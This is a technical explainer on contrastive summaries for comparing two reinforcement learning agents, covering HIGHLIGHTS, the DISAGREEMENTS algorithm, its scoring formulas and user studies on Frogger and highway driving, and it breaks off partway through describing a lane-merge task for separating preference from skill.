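# Contrastive summaries of where two reinforcement learning agents disagree

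## What comparing two agents requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula turns the result into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Two agents trained for the same task can collect similar amounts of reward and still act differently. A contrastive summary is a short selection of situations, often video clips, that shows a person where the two differ.

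People need a contrastive summary when they have to choose between two agents. Suppose a taxi company can buy either of two driving agents. In the simulator, both complete their trips without a crash, and their average rewards are almost equal. One keeps a long gap to the car ahead, while the other closes up and brakes late. Passengers would notice the difference within minutes, but the averages don't show it. Amitai and Amir (2021) describe the same choice in *I Don't Think So*. Some buyers put safety far above speed and others would give up some caution for a faster trip, so there may be no agent that is better for everyone. Developers also need to compare agents when they change a reward formula and want to know how the change affected the agent's behaviour.

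### States, actions and rewards

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained one agent for fast driving and another for comfortable driving on the same simulated city road. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

A state is the situation as the agent receives it, which here is eight numbers, including the car's speed, the speed limit, the gap to the car ahead and the colour of the next traffic light. An action is a move the agent can make, which here is a change of speed between −3 and +3 metres per second, once every second. After each action, the agent receives a reward. Both agents lose points for collisions, speeding and running red lights. The fast agent earns up to 3 points a second for driving at the speed limit. The comfort agent earns at most 1.5, and it also loses the square of the jerk, which is the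 change in acceleration from one second to the next. If a car speeds up by 3 metres per second and then immediately brakes by 3, the jerk is −6, so the comfort agent loses 36 points, while the fast agent loses none.

Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, ten points three steps from now are worth 7.29 points now.

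A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single trip, and its return is the sum of its rewards. An agent's "average reward" usually means its average return over many episodes.

The last term is the Q-value, an agent's own estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy afterwards:

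Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Here E is the expected value and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value. An agent's Q-values are estimates, so they can be wrong. They are also in the units of that agent's own reward, so a Q-value of 20 from the fast agent is not equivalent to one of 20 from the comfort agent.

### Why average reward does not settle the choice

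An average return combines thousands of decisions, and very different decisions can add up to the same total. Suppose agent A earns 100 points on every trip, while agent B earns 110 on nine trips out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Both average 100, but someone choosing between them would want to see what happens on B's tenth trip.

Agents can behave differently even when nobody intends them to. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) ran standard training methods ten times on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The resulting policies earned high returns, but the probabilities they assigned to each action differed widely from run to run. In a task where a simulated cheetah must run, one agent started with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

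More testing does not help once both agents reach the maximum score. In one benchmark in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), two policies both earned the maximum reward, and 1,000 trials could not distinguish them. The paper suggests comparing policies on other quantities, such as jitter and smoothness. This works well for a developer who knows in advance what to measure, but the taxi company may not realise that following distance matters until it sees the two cars drive.

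The reward may also omit things people care about. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress, travel time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car, and add that passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will weigh these differently. A reward with no term for the passenger's experience can give a smooth trip and a jerky one the same return. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the most common reward terms include collision penalties, speed control and distance from the centre of the lane, and some of the work it covers also penalises jerk.

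Published reward formulas can get more basic things wrong than comfort. Knox and colleagues took nine formulas from the research literature, one of them for a racing game, and calculated the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine. So a high average return is weak evidence of good driving unless the buyer also trusts the formula.

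If two agents learned from different reward formulas, their average scores are not comparable. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes one car trained with a heavy penalty for coming close to other vehicles and another trained with a penalty for arriving late. Each car can score well under its own formula while driving in a way that would lose points under the other.

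### Showing one agent at a time

People can compare agents by watching them instead of reading their scores, but nobody can watch everything. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) point out in *Summarizing agent strategies* that a self-driving car can encounter far more states than a person could review, including some that an experienced driver has never thought about. They argue for showing people an agent's behaviour in a few carefully selected states, and they list choosing between agents as one use.

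Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, had already built an algorithm that does this for a single agent. It rests on the idea that a state deserves the viewer's time if a wrong action there would be costly. Missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour, whereas missing a turn in a city matters little if the next turn will do as well. The algorithm measures the cost by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in the state:

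I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, scores every state the agent visits and keeps the states with the highest scores. It cuts a clip around each of these states, because a viewer can learn very little from a single frame. In the experiments, it ran 50 simulations. The summary budget, or the number of clips a person sees, was five. Each clip was 40 states long, with ten of those after the high-scoring state.

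Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, later replaced the score with the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. They used a version of the video game Pacman with nine actions instead of four, some of which often do the same thing, such as "left" and "up-left". An agent may ignore some actions completely, in which case the distance to the worst one carries little information. The original score is 8 for a state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, and 5 for a state with Q-values of 10, 6 and 5, although the agent has two practically equal options in the first state. The new scores are 0.1 and 4, which reverses the order. But the new score can also miss important states. If "left" and "up-left" both lead away from a ghost and every other action leads into it, the score is close to zero even though a wrong choice would kill the agent.

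Amir and Amir tested the original score on three Pacman agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents and picked the one they would want to play for them. Their odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the simulation. In a second experiment with 48 people, a variant that avoids showing too many similar clips did even better on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes.

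Separate summaries can therefore help people compare agents, at least when one agent is plainly more skilled. The agents in these experiments differed only in training time, and viewers could often see a skill that one agent had and the other lacked, such as luring ghosts and then eating them. Two competent agents with different driving styles are harder to compare. The choice of clips can also mislead viewers. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) found that people who saw only an agent's good moments, or only its bad ones, could form wrong expectations of its performance.

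### What two separate summaries leave out

Amitai and Amir argue that a method which summarises each agent separately is unsuitable for comparing them. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two driving agents, A and B, face three states, in each of which they can brake, hold their speed or speed up. The table gives their Q-values and both versions of the HIGHLIGHTS score.

| State | A: brake / hold / speed up | B: brake / hold / speed up | Best minus worst (A, B) | Best minus second best (A, B) |
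|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 9 / 2 / 0 | 9 / 3 / 1 | 9, 8 | 7, 6 |
| Traffic light turns red | 8 / 3 / 1 | 8 / 3 / 2 | 7, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Slow car ahead | 3 / 6 / 5 | 3 / 5 / 6 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each summary has room for two clips and, for simplicity, each clip shows a single state. Both summaries then show the pedestrian and the red light. Both agents brake in these situations, so a viewer would conclude that they drive alike. The summaries leave out the slow car, behind which A holds its speed and B speeds up. On a busy road, that situation may come up far more often than the other two, but neither version of the score accounts for how often a state occurs.

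The pattern in the table follows from how close the two agents' Q-values are. A disagreement state is one in which two policies choose different actions. Suppose A chooses action a and B chooses action b in such a state, and their Q-values for any one action differ by at most δ. B's Q-value for b is at least as high as its Q-value for a. Moving from B's estimates to A's can raise the value of a by at most δ and lower the value of b by at most δ, so A's Q-value for a exceeds its Q-value for b by at most 2δ. A's best-minus-second-best score in that state is therefore at most 2δ, and the same holds for B. In the table δ is 1, so the limit is 2, and the pedestrian and the red light score well above it. The more closely two agents' estimates match, the lower their disagreements must rank, and a short summary drops the lowest-ranked states first. Agents whose estimates are far apart can still disagree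 in high-scoring states, where separate summaries are more likely to reveal the disagreement.

Even when the two summaries differ, the difference may come only from the choice of clips. If A's clips show it stopping for a pedestrian and B's show it joining a motorway, the viewer cannot tell whether B would also have stopped for the pedestrian. Amitai and Amir's participants struggled to pick the better of two competent game-playing agents from separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Viewers may not notice the problem. In the Pacman experiments, people's confidence did not always match their accuracy, and Amir and Amir suspected that viewers trusted a short summary because they did not know what it had left out.

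The remedy is to put both agents in the same state. Amir and Amir suggested in 2018 that a user who wants to compare two agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently.

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Actions to Words* that selected clips show local behaviour but give little insight into an agent's overall strategy, which viewers have to piece together themselves. This objection applies to clips of any kind. In their study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred summaries written by a language model to HIGHLIGHTS clips, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they matched a summary to the right agent.

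### Actions, outcomes and rewards

Even when both agents are in the same state, a method has to specify what to contrast. In the earlier example, the slow car might be 40 metres ahead of the agent's car, with both moving at 12 metres per second on a road with a limit of 14.

The simplest contrast is between actions, as when A holds its speed and B speeds up by 2 metres per second. Amitai and Amir define disagreement this way, and to find it a method only has to compare the actions the two policies choose in the same state. But a difference in actions may not matter. Two cars may pass a slower vehicle on opposite sides and end up in the same place a few seconds later.

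A summary can also contrast the outcomes predicted further ahead. After ten seconds, A is still 40 metres behind the slow car, and B is 20 metres behind it. A passenger can judge that difference without knowing anything about Q-values. Gajcin and colleagues compare agents by the states they reach after a fixed number of steps. Such a comparison requires a simulator or another way to predict what each action leads to. The result also depends on how far ahead the outcomes are predicted, since the two gaps differ by only 2 metres after one second.

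Rewards are the third thing to contrast, and they can help explain why the agents act differently. If the slow car is 5 metres long, the formulas of Braoui and colleagues give B's choice about 11 points more than A's over the ten seconds under the fast reward, and about 3 points less under the comfort reward. Both formulas give B credit for its higher speed and shorter gap, but the comfort formula also deducts 8 points for the jerk at the start and end of the acceleration. Users need to see the separate terms as well as the totals to learn that the jerk penalty reversed the result.

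## Ranking disagreements in Frogger and highway driving

Two agents may disagree in thousands of states, but a person has time to look at only a few. Amitai and Amir wrote an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, that searches for these states, ranks them and makes video clips of the highest-ranked ones. They tested it on Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, and on simulated highway driving.

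### Finding the disagreements

In a very small task, a computer could go through every state and list the ones where the two policies choose different actions. Driving has too many states for that, so DISAGREEMENTS only compares the policies in states that come up during a simulated episode. One agent, the leader, acts, and its actions decide which states the episode visits. The algorithm keeps checking what the other agent would do. An episode goes as follows:

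1. The algorithm looks up the action that each policy chooses in the current state.
2. If the actions are the same, the leader takes the action and the episode moves on to the next state.
3. If the actions differ, the algorithm records a disagreement state.
4. The other agent then takes over for h steps, and the algorithm records the states it reaches. This short trajectory is the agent's branch.
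5. The algorithm resets the simulator to the disagreement state. The leader takes its own action there, and the episode continues from step 1.

The leader's branch consists of the h states that it visits next in the main episode, so it doesn't need a separate run.

In the earlier example, two cars come up behind a slow car, and A holds its speed while B speeds up. If A is the leader, B drives for h steps and closes the gap, then the simulator puts every car back where it was before those steps and A stays behind the slow car. The two policies probably disagree again one step later because the slow car is still there, so one traffic situation can produce a long run of nearly identical disagreements.

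Each disagreement adds a branch of h simulation steps, so a 100-step episode with 30 disagreements and h = 10 takes 100 + 30 × 10 = 400 steps. This is practical in a simple simulator, and the algorithm only has to run once for each pair of agents.

After ten episodes, the agents swap roles and the algorithm runs again, because the leader's habits limit which situations the comparison can cover. If A nearly always keeps to the right lane, the episodes it leads contain few situations in the left lane, where B may spend most of its time. When B leads, the comparison can also cover what A would do there. The algorithm produces one summary for each leader.

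Amitai and Amir used these settings:

| Setting | Frogger | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Summary budget (clips) | 5 | 5 |
| States in each clip | 10 | 20 |
| Steps in each branch (h) | 5 | 10 |
| Most states two clips may share | 3 | 5 |

Ten episodes are enough to find common disagreements but can easily miss a rare one.

### Scoring the end states

The algorithm ranks disagreements by where the two branches end. It judges the end states by the agents' own Q-values. To make the two agents' values comparable, it first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

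Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

Min Q and max Q are the agent's lowest and highest Q-values over all states and actions. If they are −10 and 30, a Q-value of 20 is rescaled to 30/40 = 0.75. Multiplying all the agent's rewards by ten would not change this number. An agent's value for a state, V(s), is its highest rescaled Q-value in that state.

Let x be the state at the end of the leader's branch and y the state at the end of the other agent's branch. The last-state score adds up both agents' values for each end state and takes the absolute difference:

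score = | (V_leader(x) + V_other(x)) − (V_leader(y) + V_other(y)) |

The score ranges from 0 to 2. The table gives four invented cases. Each pair of numbers is the leader's value for a state and then the other agent's.

| Case | Leader's end state | Other agent's end state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents prefer the leader's end state | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Each prefers its own, the leader more strongly | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4 |
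| Each prefers its own equally strongly | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0 |
| The branches end in the same state | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |

In the top row, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1.0. Both agents value the leader's end state more highly, which suggests that the other agent made a mistake. When each agent values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.2 and the score is 0. This case ranks last, tied with a disagreement that made no difference, even though the agents strongly disagree about which end state is better.

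The formula can be rearranged to give a score of |p − q|, where p is the amount by which the leader prefers its own end state to the other agent's, and q is the amount by which the other agent prefers its own end state to the leader's. In the top row, p is 0.5 and q is −0.5, so the score is 1. If each agent prefers its own end state, p and q are both positive and partly or wholly cancel out.

The last-state score is therefore good at finding differences in skill but poor at finding differences in preference. A taxi company choosing between a cautious car and a fast one would want to see the conflicts that the score ranks lowest. Summing |p| and |q| instead would give the pure conflict a score of 1.2, higher than the apparent mistake in the top row. Gajcin and colleagues used Amitai and Amir's method of collecting disagreements and added a filter meant to separate preferences from differences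 in skill.

The cancellation also depends on the rescaling, which a single extreme Q-value can distort. Suppose most of A's Q-values lie between 0 and 20, but one action that leads to a crash has a Q-value of −180. After rescaling, 0 becomes 0.9 and 20 becomes 1, so A's values for ordinary states differ by at most 0.1. If B's values are spread over the whole range, B's estimates largely decide the ranking. B might then prefer its action by 0.6 while A prefers its own by only 0.06, giving a score of 0.54, even if the choice matters as much to A as to B.

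The score leaves out rewards and penalties from the branch itself, because the value of an end state covers only the reward that an agent expects from that point on. If B runs a red light during its branch and then reaches a good position, the penalty doesn't lower the value of the end state. The score also ignores how often a disagreement comes up, so a conflict that occurs once in ten episodes can displace one that occurs every minute.

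### Why a single state is not enough

Scoring only the disagreement state, without the branches, would take less computation. In the first version of their paper, Amitai and Amir described such a score, called "Better Than You". It measures an agent's confidence in an action by dividing the action's Q-value by the sum of the Q-values of all available actions. For each agent, it takes the gap between the agent's confidence in its own action and its confidence in the other agent's action, then adds the two gaps.

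Suppose two cars would each overtake a slow vehicle, A on the left and B on the right. A gives passing on the left a Q-value of 8, and gives passing on the right and staying behind 1 each. Its confidence is then 0.8 in passing on the left and 0.1 in passing on the right, a gap of 0.7. If B's Q-values are the mirror image, its gap is also 0.7 and the total is 1.4, even though the two cars may soon be in the same place again.

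In the earlier slow-car example, A's Q-values for braking, holding and speeding up were 3, 6 and 5, and B's were 3, 5 and 6. Each agent's confidence in holding and speeding up differs by 1/14, for a total of about 0.14. The overtaking disagreement's single-state score is ten times as high, although the overtaking may change nothing and the slow-car disagreement halves the distance to the car in front.

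Scores based on one state go wrong here because they depend entirely on the agents' estimates of what will happen. Amitai and Amir point out that each agent can rate the other's choice as poor and both can be wrong. The algorithm runs the branches, so it at least checks whether the agents end up in different places. It still uses their estimates to judge those places, so an error that both agents share can distort the ranking.

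Comparing only the last states can miss differences in how the agents reached them. If A changes lanes smoothly and B cuts in just ahead of a lorry, but both cars end up in the same position, the last-state score would be zero despite the difference in driving. The length of the branch also matters, since a short one may end before the consequences appear and a long one may end after the agents have faced several new decisions.

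Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) encountered the problem of rejoining branches in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Their method, COViz, adapts DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent. In every state the agent visits, the simulator makes it take its second-best action once and then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. A clip shows this alternative next to what the agent actually did, so the viewer can see what the agent gained or gave up.

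Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing states with large gaps between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. The two branches were almost identical because the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path straight after the forced action, just as a driver forced out of a good lane steers back into it. The researchers then switched to the last-state score, which in the single-agent version is the difference between the agent's own values for the two end states. Because only one agent assigns the values, there are no opposing preferences to cancel out.

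The COViz paper notes that the effect depends on the task. On a highway, a car can usually undo one odd move, but in other tasks a move may be irreversible. Branches from two different agents are also less likely to rejoin, because each agent keeps following its own policy after the disagreement. The COViz result is therefore a reason for caution about single-state scores, but it doesn't show how often two-agent branches rejoin.

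### Choosing and showing the clips

A ranking alone would not give a useful summary. The five highest scores might all come from consecutive moments behind the same slow car. DISAGREEMENTS therefore applies three rules when it picks the clips:

- No two clips may start in the same state or end in the same state.
- The two branches may not pass through the same state one step before the end. If they do, the agents had already come back together, and only the final step separates them.
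- Two clips may not share more than a set number of states, which was three in Frogger and five on the highway.

Because these rules compare exact states, two clips from different episodes can still show nearly the same traffic situation, with the cars just a metre further apart in one of them. Amitai and Amir list more varied summaries as future work.

Each clip has the disagreement in the middle, so the viewer sees the two agents move together and then separate. Coloured rectangles mark the agents. Amitai's doctoral thesis outline, *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (2023), shows a highway example in which both agents start from the same position, then the one in the red box stays in the top lane while the one in the black box moves to the bottom lane. The clips fade in and out so that viewers notice when one ends and the next begins.

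### Finding the better Frogger player

The first user study tested whether the clips help people pick the more skilled agent. Frogger suits this question because the game score shows which agent plays better. Amitai and Amir trained three agents and averaged their scores over ten games:

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 episodes | 110,000 |
| Limited vision | 2,000 episodes, with a poorer view of approaching cars | 55,000 |
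| Mid-range | 1,000 episodes | 50,000 |

All three agents could play Frogger reasonably well. Amitai and Amir had confirmed in an earlier experiment that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people compare Frogger agents that differ widely in skill, but they expected those summaries to fail when every agent was decent.

The participants were 74 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and randomly split into two groups. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video for each agent, made with the version of the score that compares the best and second-best Q-values. The other watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos for each pair of agents, with each agent leading in one. Everyone compared all three pairs in random order and could replay the videos as often as they liked. For each pair, they chose the better player, rated their confidence and explained their choice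 in writing. They were paid three dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer.

People who watched DISAGREEMENTS videos did better on every pair. Amitai and Amir measured the effect size with the rank-biserial correlation. When answers can only be right or wrong, it equals the difference between the two groups' success rates, so it can be read in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods worked equally well.

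| Pair | Gain in success rate over HIGHLIGHTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | about 49 points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | about 49 points | 0.000017 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | about 24 points | 0.018 |

A gain of 49 percentage points means that at most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group picked the expert, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Tossing a coin would have done roughly as well, even though the expert scored about twice as many points in the game as either of the other agents.

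The larger gains seem to be partly due to one unlucky clip. The expert's HIGHLIGHTS summary showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs, which some viewers took as a sign of indecision. One wrote that the rival agent "seems to have a plan and is going with it". The clip could have affected both comparisons that involved the expert, which are the two with gains of 49 points. The 24-point gain, from the pair without the expert, may therefore be a better guide to what the method adds in general.

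But the two agents' average scores in that comparison differ by only 10%, and each average comes from just ten games. If scores vary a lot between games, the ranking of the two agents is not very certain.

The DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents on the same screen and saw moments selected using the last-state score, and either could have helped. Showing another group randomly chosen disagreements side by side would have separated the two effects, but the study had no such group. The amount of footage also differed, with each agent appearing in ten clips in the DISAGREEMENTS videos and five in the HIGHLIGHTS videos.

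People did not notice that the DISAGREEMENTS videos had helped them make far better choices. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in their answers or their satisfaction with the summaries (p = 0.17 for satisfaction), so a company that chose a summary method by asking users which one they liked would have had no reason to pick DISAGREEMENTS.

### Recognising preferences on the highway

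The second study asked whether people can tell what an agent prefers when neither agent is better. Amitai and Amir trained three highway agents for 2,000 episodes each. All of them earned reward for avoiding collisions, but their other goals differed:

- ClearLane earned reward for high speed and for a long distance to the nearest car in front.
- SocialDistance earned reward for keeping away from several of the nearest cars.
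- FastRight earned reward for high speed and for driving in the right lane, which is at the bottom of the screen.

This time, each of the 45 participants saw both kinds of summary, in random order. They compared FastRight with SocialDistance and ClearLane with FastRight, and for each pair they answered two questions about which agent had more of a certain trait. The reward formulas determined the correct answers. The researchers left out the pair of SocialDistance and ClearLane because the two agents are alike in keeping their distance. This kept the study short but removed the pair that people would have found hardest to tell apart.

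The results were mixed. For FastRight and SocialDistance, people did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.014). Most of this difference came from one question that people often got wrong after watching the HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Amitai and Amir attributed these errors to chance, since every clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of SocialDistance happened to show the agent in the bottom lane, so it seemed to favour the right lane.

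For ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). Chance was again the likely cause. In some clips, ClearLane drove faster than FastRight because there were no other cars in its lane. Its reward formula encourages speeding up in a clear lane, but viewers mistook ClearLane for the agent that put less weight on keeping its distance.

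Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying preferences. The evidence for this is thin. DISAGREEMENTS did better in one comparison largely because HIGHLIGHTS did badly by chance, and a non-significant difference among 45 people does not show that the two methods are equally good.

The formula for the last-state score may be another reason the highway results were weaker. The Frogger agents all had the same goal and differed only in skill, so an end state that looked good to one would usually look good to the others. On the highway, an agent that favors speed and one that favors distance will often each prefer their own end state, and their values then cancel out. The five clips may therefore have left out the disagreements that best show the difference in driving style. The study did not test this, since it had no summaries made with a different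 score.

Participants had no clear favourite, and most found the two kinds of summary equally helpful. Among the rest, more people favoured DISAGREEMENTS for being helpful and having less irrelevant material, while more favoured HIGHLIGHTS for being pleasant to watch. Ratings of confidence and satisfaction again did not differ significantly.

### What the method requires

DISAGREEMENTS needs a simulator that it can reset to an earlier moment, including the position and speed of every other car. This is impossible on a real road. If the simulated drivers behave differently after each reset, the two branches may end differently by chance. The algorithm runs each branch only once, so it cannot average out this variation.

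The agents must choose from a short list of separate actions, such as changing lanes or speeding up. If they set the exact angle of a steering wheel, two nearly identical agents would choose slightly different angles in almost every state, and nearly everything would count as a disagreement. The agents must also be deterministic and greedy, always taking the action with their highest Q-value, because an agent that acts partly at random could disagree with an exact copy of itself.

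The last requirement is access to both agents' Q-values. A developer comparing two versions of the same agent will have them, but a taxi company buying a finished product may not. Some training methods don't produce Q-values. The last-state score needs only one value for each end state, so it could in principle also work with an agent that estimates how good each state is but not each action.

Even when all of this is available, the method can only reveal differences. If both cars misjudge cyclists in the same way, they will choose the same actions and the summary will contain no cyclists. A buyer who wants to know whether either car is safe needs other tests as well.

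### Later work

The COViz studies also provide evidence about what viewers need besides a pair of branches. Amitai and colleagues trained three highway agents that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right lane. In the first study, 115 people watched clips of each agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritized. One group saw ordinary clips, and a second saw clips with the alternative branch. A third saw ordinary clips with a bar chart that split the agent's Q-value into its separate rewards, and a fourth saw both the branches and the chart. In the second study, 49 people each tried the branches, the chart and the combination.

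| Explanation | Correct answers, study 1 | Correct answers, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | not tested |
| Clips with the alternative branch | 42% | 40% |
| Chart of separate rewards | 45% | 48% |
| Branches and chart together | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001), while the branches and the chart did not differ significantly. A clip shows what an action leads to, and the chart shows which reward leads the agent to choose it. DISAGREEMENTS clips do not show the rewards, which may be why viewers of the highway clips misread ClearLane's speed. People's preferences again did not match their results. In the second study, 57% ranked the branches alone first and 53% ranked the combination last.

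Few researchers have extended the comparison of two agents itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works under policy comparison, including Amitai and Amir's.

The most direct successor, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), tests whether people can tell if an agent has improved after they have corrected it. The agent moved around a grid, gaining points for collecting blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and each step it took. The researchers had trained six policies in advance with different priorities. Participants watched the agent, marked the moves they disliked and said what it should have done. The system then picked the available policy that agreed most often with their corrections and offered it as an update. This happened five times, and the new policy was sometimes worse than the old one.

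The 280 participants formed four groups. A control group only received a notice that the agent had changed, and the system applied every update automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. They differed only in which board, or layout of the grid, they saw:

- the board on which they had just given feedback
- a board picked at random from a set of 18
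- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most

This design provides the comparison that the Frogger study lacked. People who saw the board with the largest difference judged more accurately which policy was better on average over all 18 boards than people who saw a random board (p < 0.0001) or the feedback board (p = 0.003). All three groups watched the policies side by side, so the gain must come from the choice of board.

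The benefit was greatest for harmful updates. People who saw the board with the largest difference judged these correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the feedback board (p = 0.0002). The feedback-board group accepted most of the harmful updates, perhaps because the new policy often did improve on the board they had corrected. They were better at judging that board but learned little from it about the others. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three groups, as in Amitai and Amir's experiments.

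Solomon and colleagues replaced the last-state score with one that compares whole episodes instead of branches. They measured the difference with the points formula that participants had learned, not with the agents' Q-values. This keeps the two agents' preferences from cancelling out, and it works for agents that have no Q-values. But someone has to supply a formula for what counts as good, and a taxi company could do so only if it already knew how much it valued comfort, speed and following distance.

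The board with the largest difference can also mislead. Suppose an updated policy scores one point more than the old one on each of 17 boards and ten points less on the eighteenth. The updated policy is better by seven points overall, but the method would pick the eighteenth board and show the old policy winning. Summarizing several boards or telling viewers how often each policy wins would reduce this risk.

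*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would test explanations by a measured result instead of satisfaction ratings. A language model would be given a faulty agent and an explanation method, and asked to repair the agent. The method would earn credit if the repaired agent performed better than one that the language model repaired without an explanation. The researchers expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the fault. They plan to include HIGHLIGHTS but have not listed DISAGREEMENTS, which would need a second agent for comparison, such as a version from before the fault appeared.

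## Separating preference from skill in a lane merge

The last-state score tends to rank conflicts lowest when each agent favours its own outcome. Gajcin and colleagues designed a filter to find these conflicts and tested it on cars that had to merge into a lane where another car was already driving.

The paper calls a difference between two agents ability-based if one does the task worse than the other, and preference-based if both are competent but favour different outcomes. If a car brakes too late because it has had too little training, the difference is in ability, and every buyer would pick the car that brakes on time. If one competent car slows down to merge behind the traffic and another speeds up to merge ahead of it, the difference is in preference, and two sensible buyers could choose differently. Developers also need to know which kind of difference they are looking at, because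 more training may remove an ability difference, but a preference that comes from the reward formula will remain until someone changes the formula.

### Three conditions

The method first collects disagreement states and pairs of branches in the same way as DISAGREEMENTS. Gajcin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each pair of agents, let each branch run for up to ten steps, and then kept only the disagreements that met three conditions.

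The first condition is that both agents are confident in their choice. To measure confidence, the method applies a softmax, which turns an agent's Q-values in a state into positive shares that add up to 1. The agent's confidence is the largest share:

c(s) = maxₐ e^Q(s, a) / Σ_b e^Q(s, b)

The average of the two agents' confidences must be above a threshold α, which was 0.8.

The second condition is that the agents value the disagreement state similarly. Their highest Q-values there, rescaled to between 0 and 1 as in DISAGREEMENTS, must differ by less than β, which was set to 0.1.

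The third condition is that the agents assign about the same value to their own end states. A's value for the end of A's branch and B's value for the end of B's branch must differ by less than γ, also 0.1.

Two equally skilled agents should estimate about the same potential in a situation and achieve about the same amount of it, each measured by its own standards. If they do, and each is confident in its own choice, they probably disagree because they have different preferences.

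In this example with invented numbers, a car in the centre lane has to move right, but another car is alongside. The agent can slow down, speed up, steer left, steer right or change nothing. Agent A slows down. Its Q-values are 12 for slowing down, 9 for changing nothing and 5 for each of the other three actions, so its confidence is e¹² / (e¹² + e⁹ + 3e⁵) = 0.95. Agent B speeds up. Its Q-values are 20 for speeding up, 18 for changing nothing and 10 for each of the others, so its confidence is 0.88. The average confidence is 0.92.

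If A's Q-values run from −16 to 24 over the whole task, its best Q-value of 12 is rescaled to 28/40 = 0.70. If B's run from −18 to 32, its best Q-value of 20 is rescaled to 38/50 = 0.76. The table shows how the filter handles this disagreement in two cases. In the first, both cars merge smoothly. In the second, B speeds up too late and gets stuck beside the other car.

| Condition | Limit | Both merge smoothly | B gets stuck |
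|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | above 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Values of the disagreement state (A, B) | less than 0.1 apart | 0.70, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.76 |
| Values of their own end states (A, B) | less than 0.1 apart | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.80, 0.55 |
| Result | | kept as a preference difference | discarded |

In the second case, B started with good prospects and wasted them, which points to a lack of skill.

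### The merging task

The task is a simplified version of one from *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), a study of how people learn what a self-driving car is trying to achieve. In Gajcin and colleagues' version, the agent's car starts in the middle of three lanes at a speed of 15 and can reach 20. It has to merge into the right lane, where another car drives straight ahead at a constant speed. At each step, the agent can raise or lower its speed by 10%, change its steering angle by 3 degrees in either direction, or do neither. It observes the position, heading, speed and steering angle of both cars.

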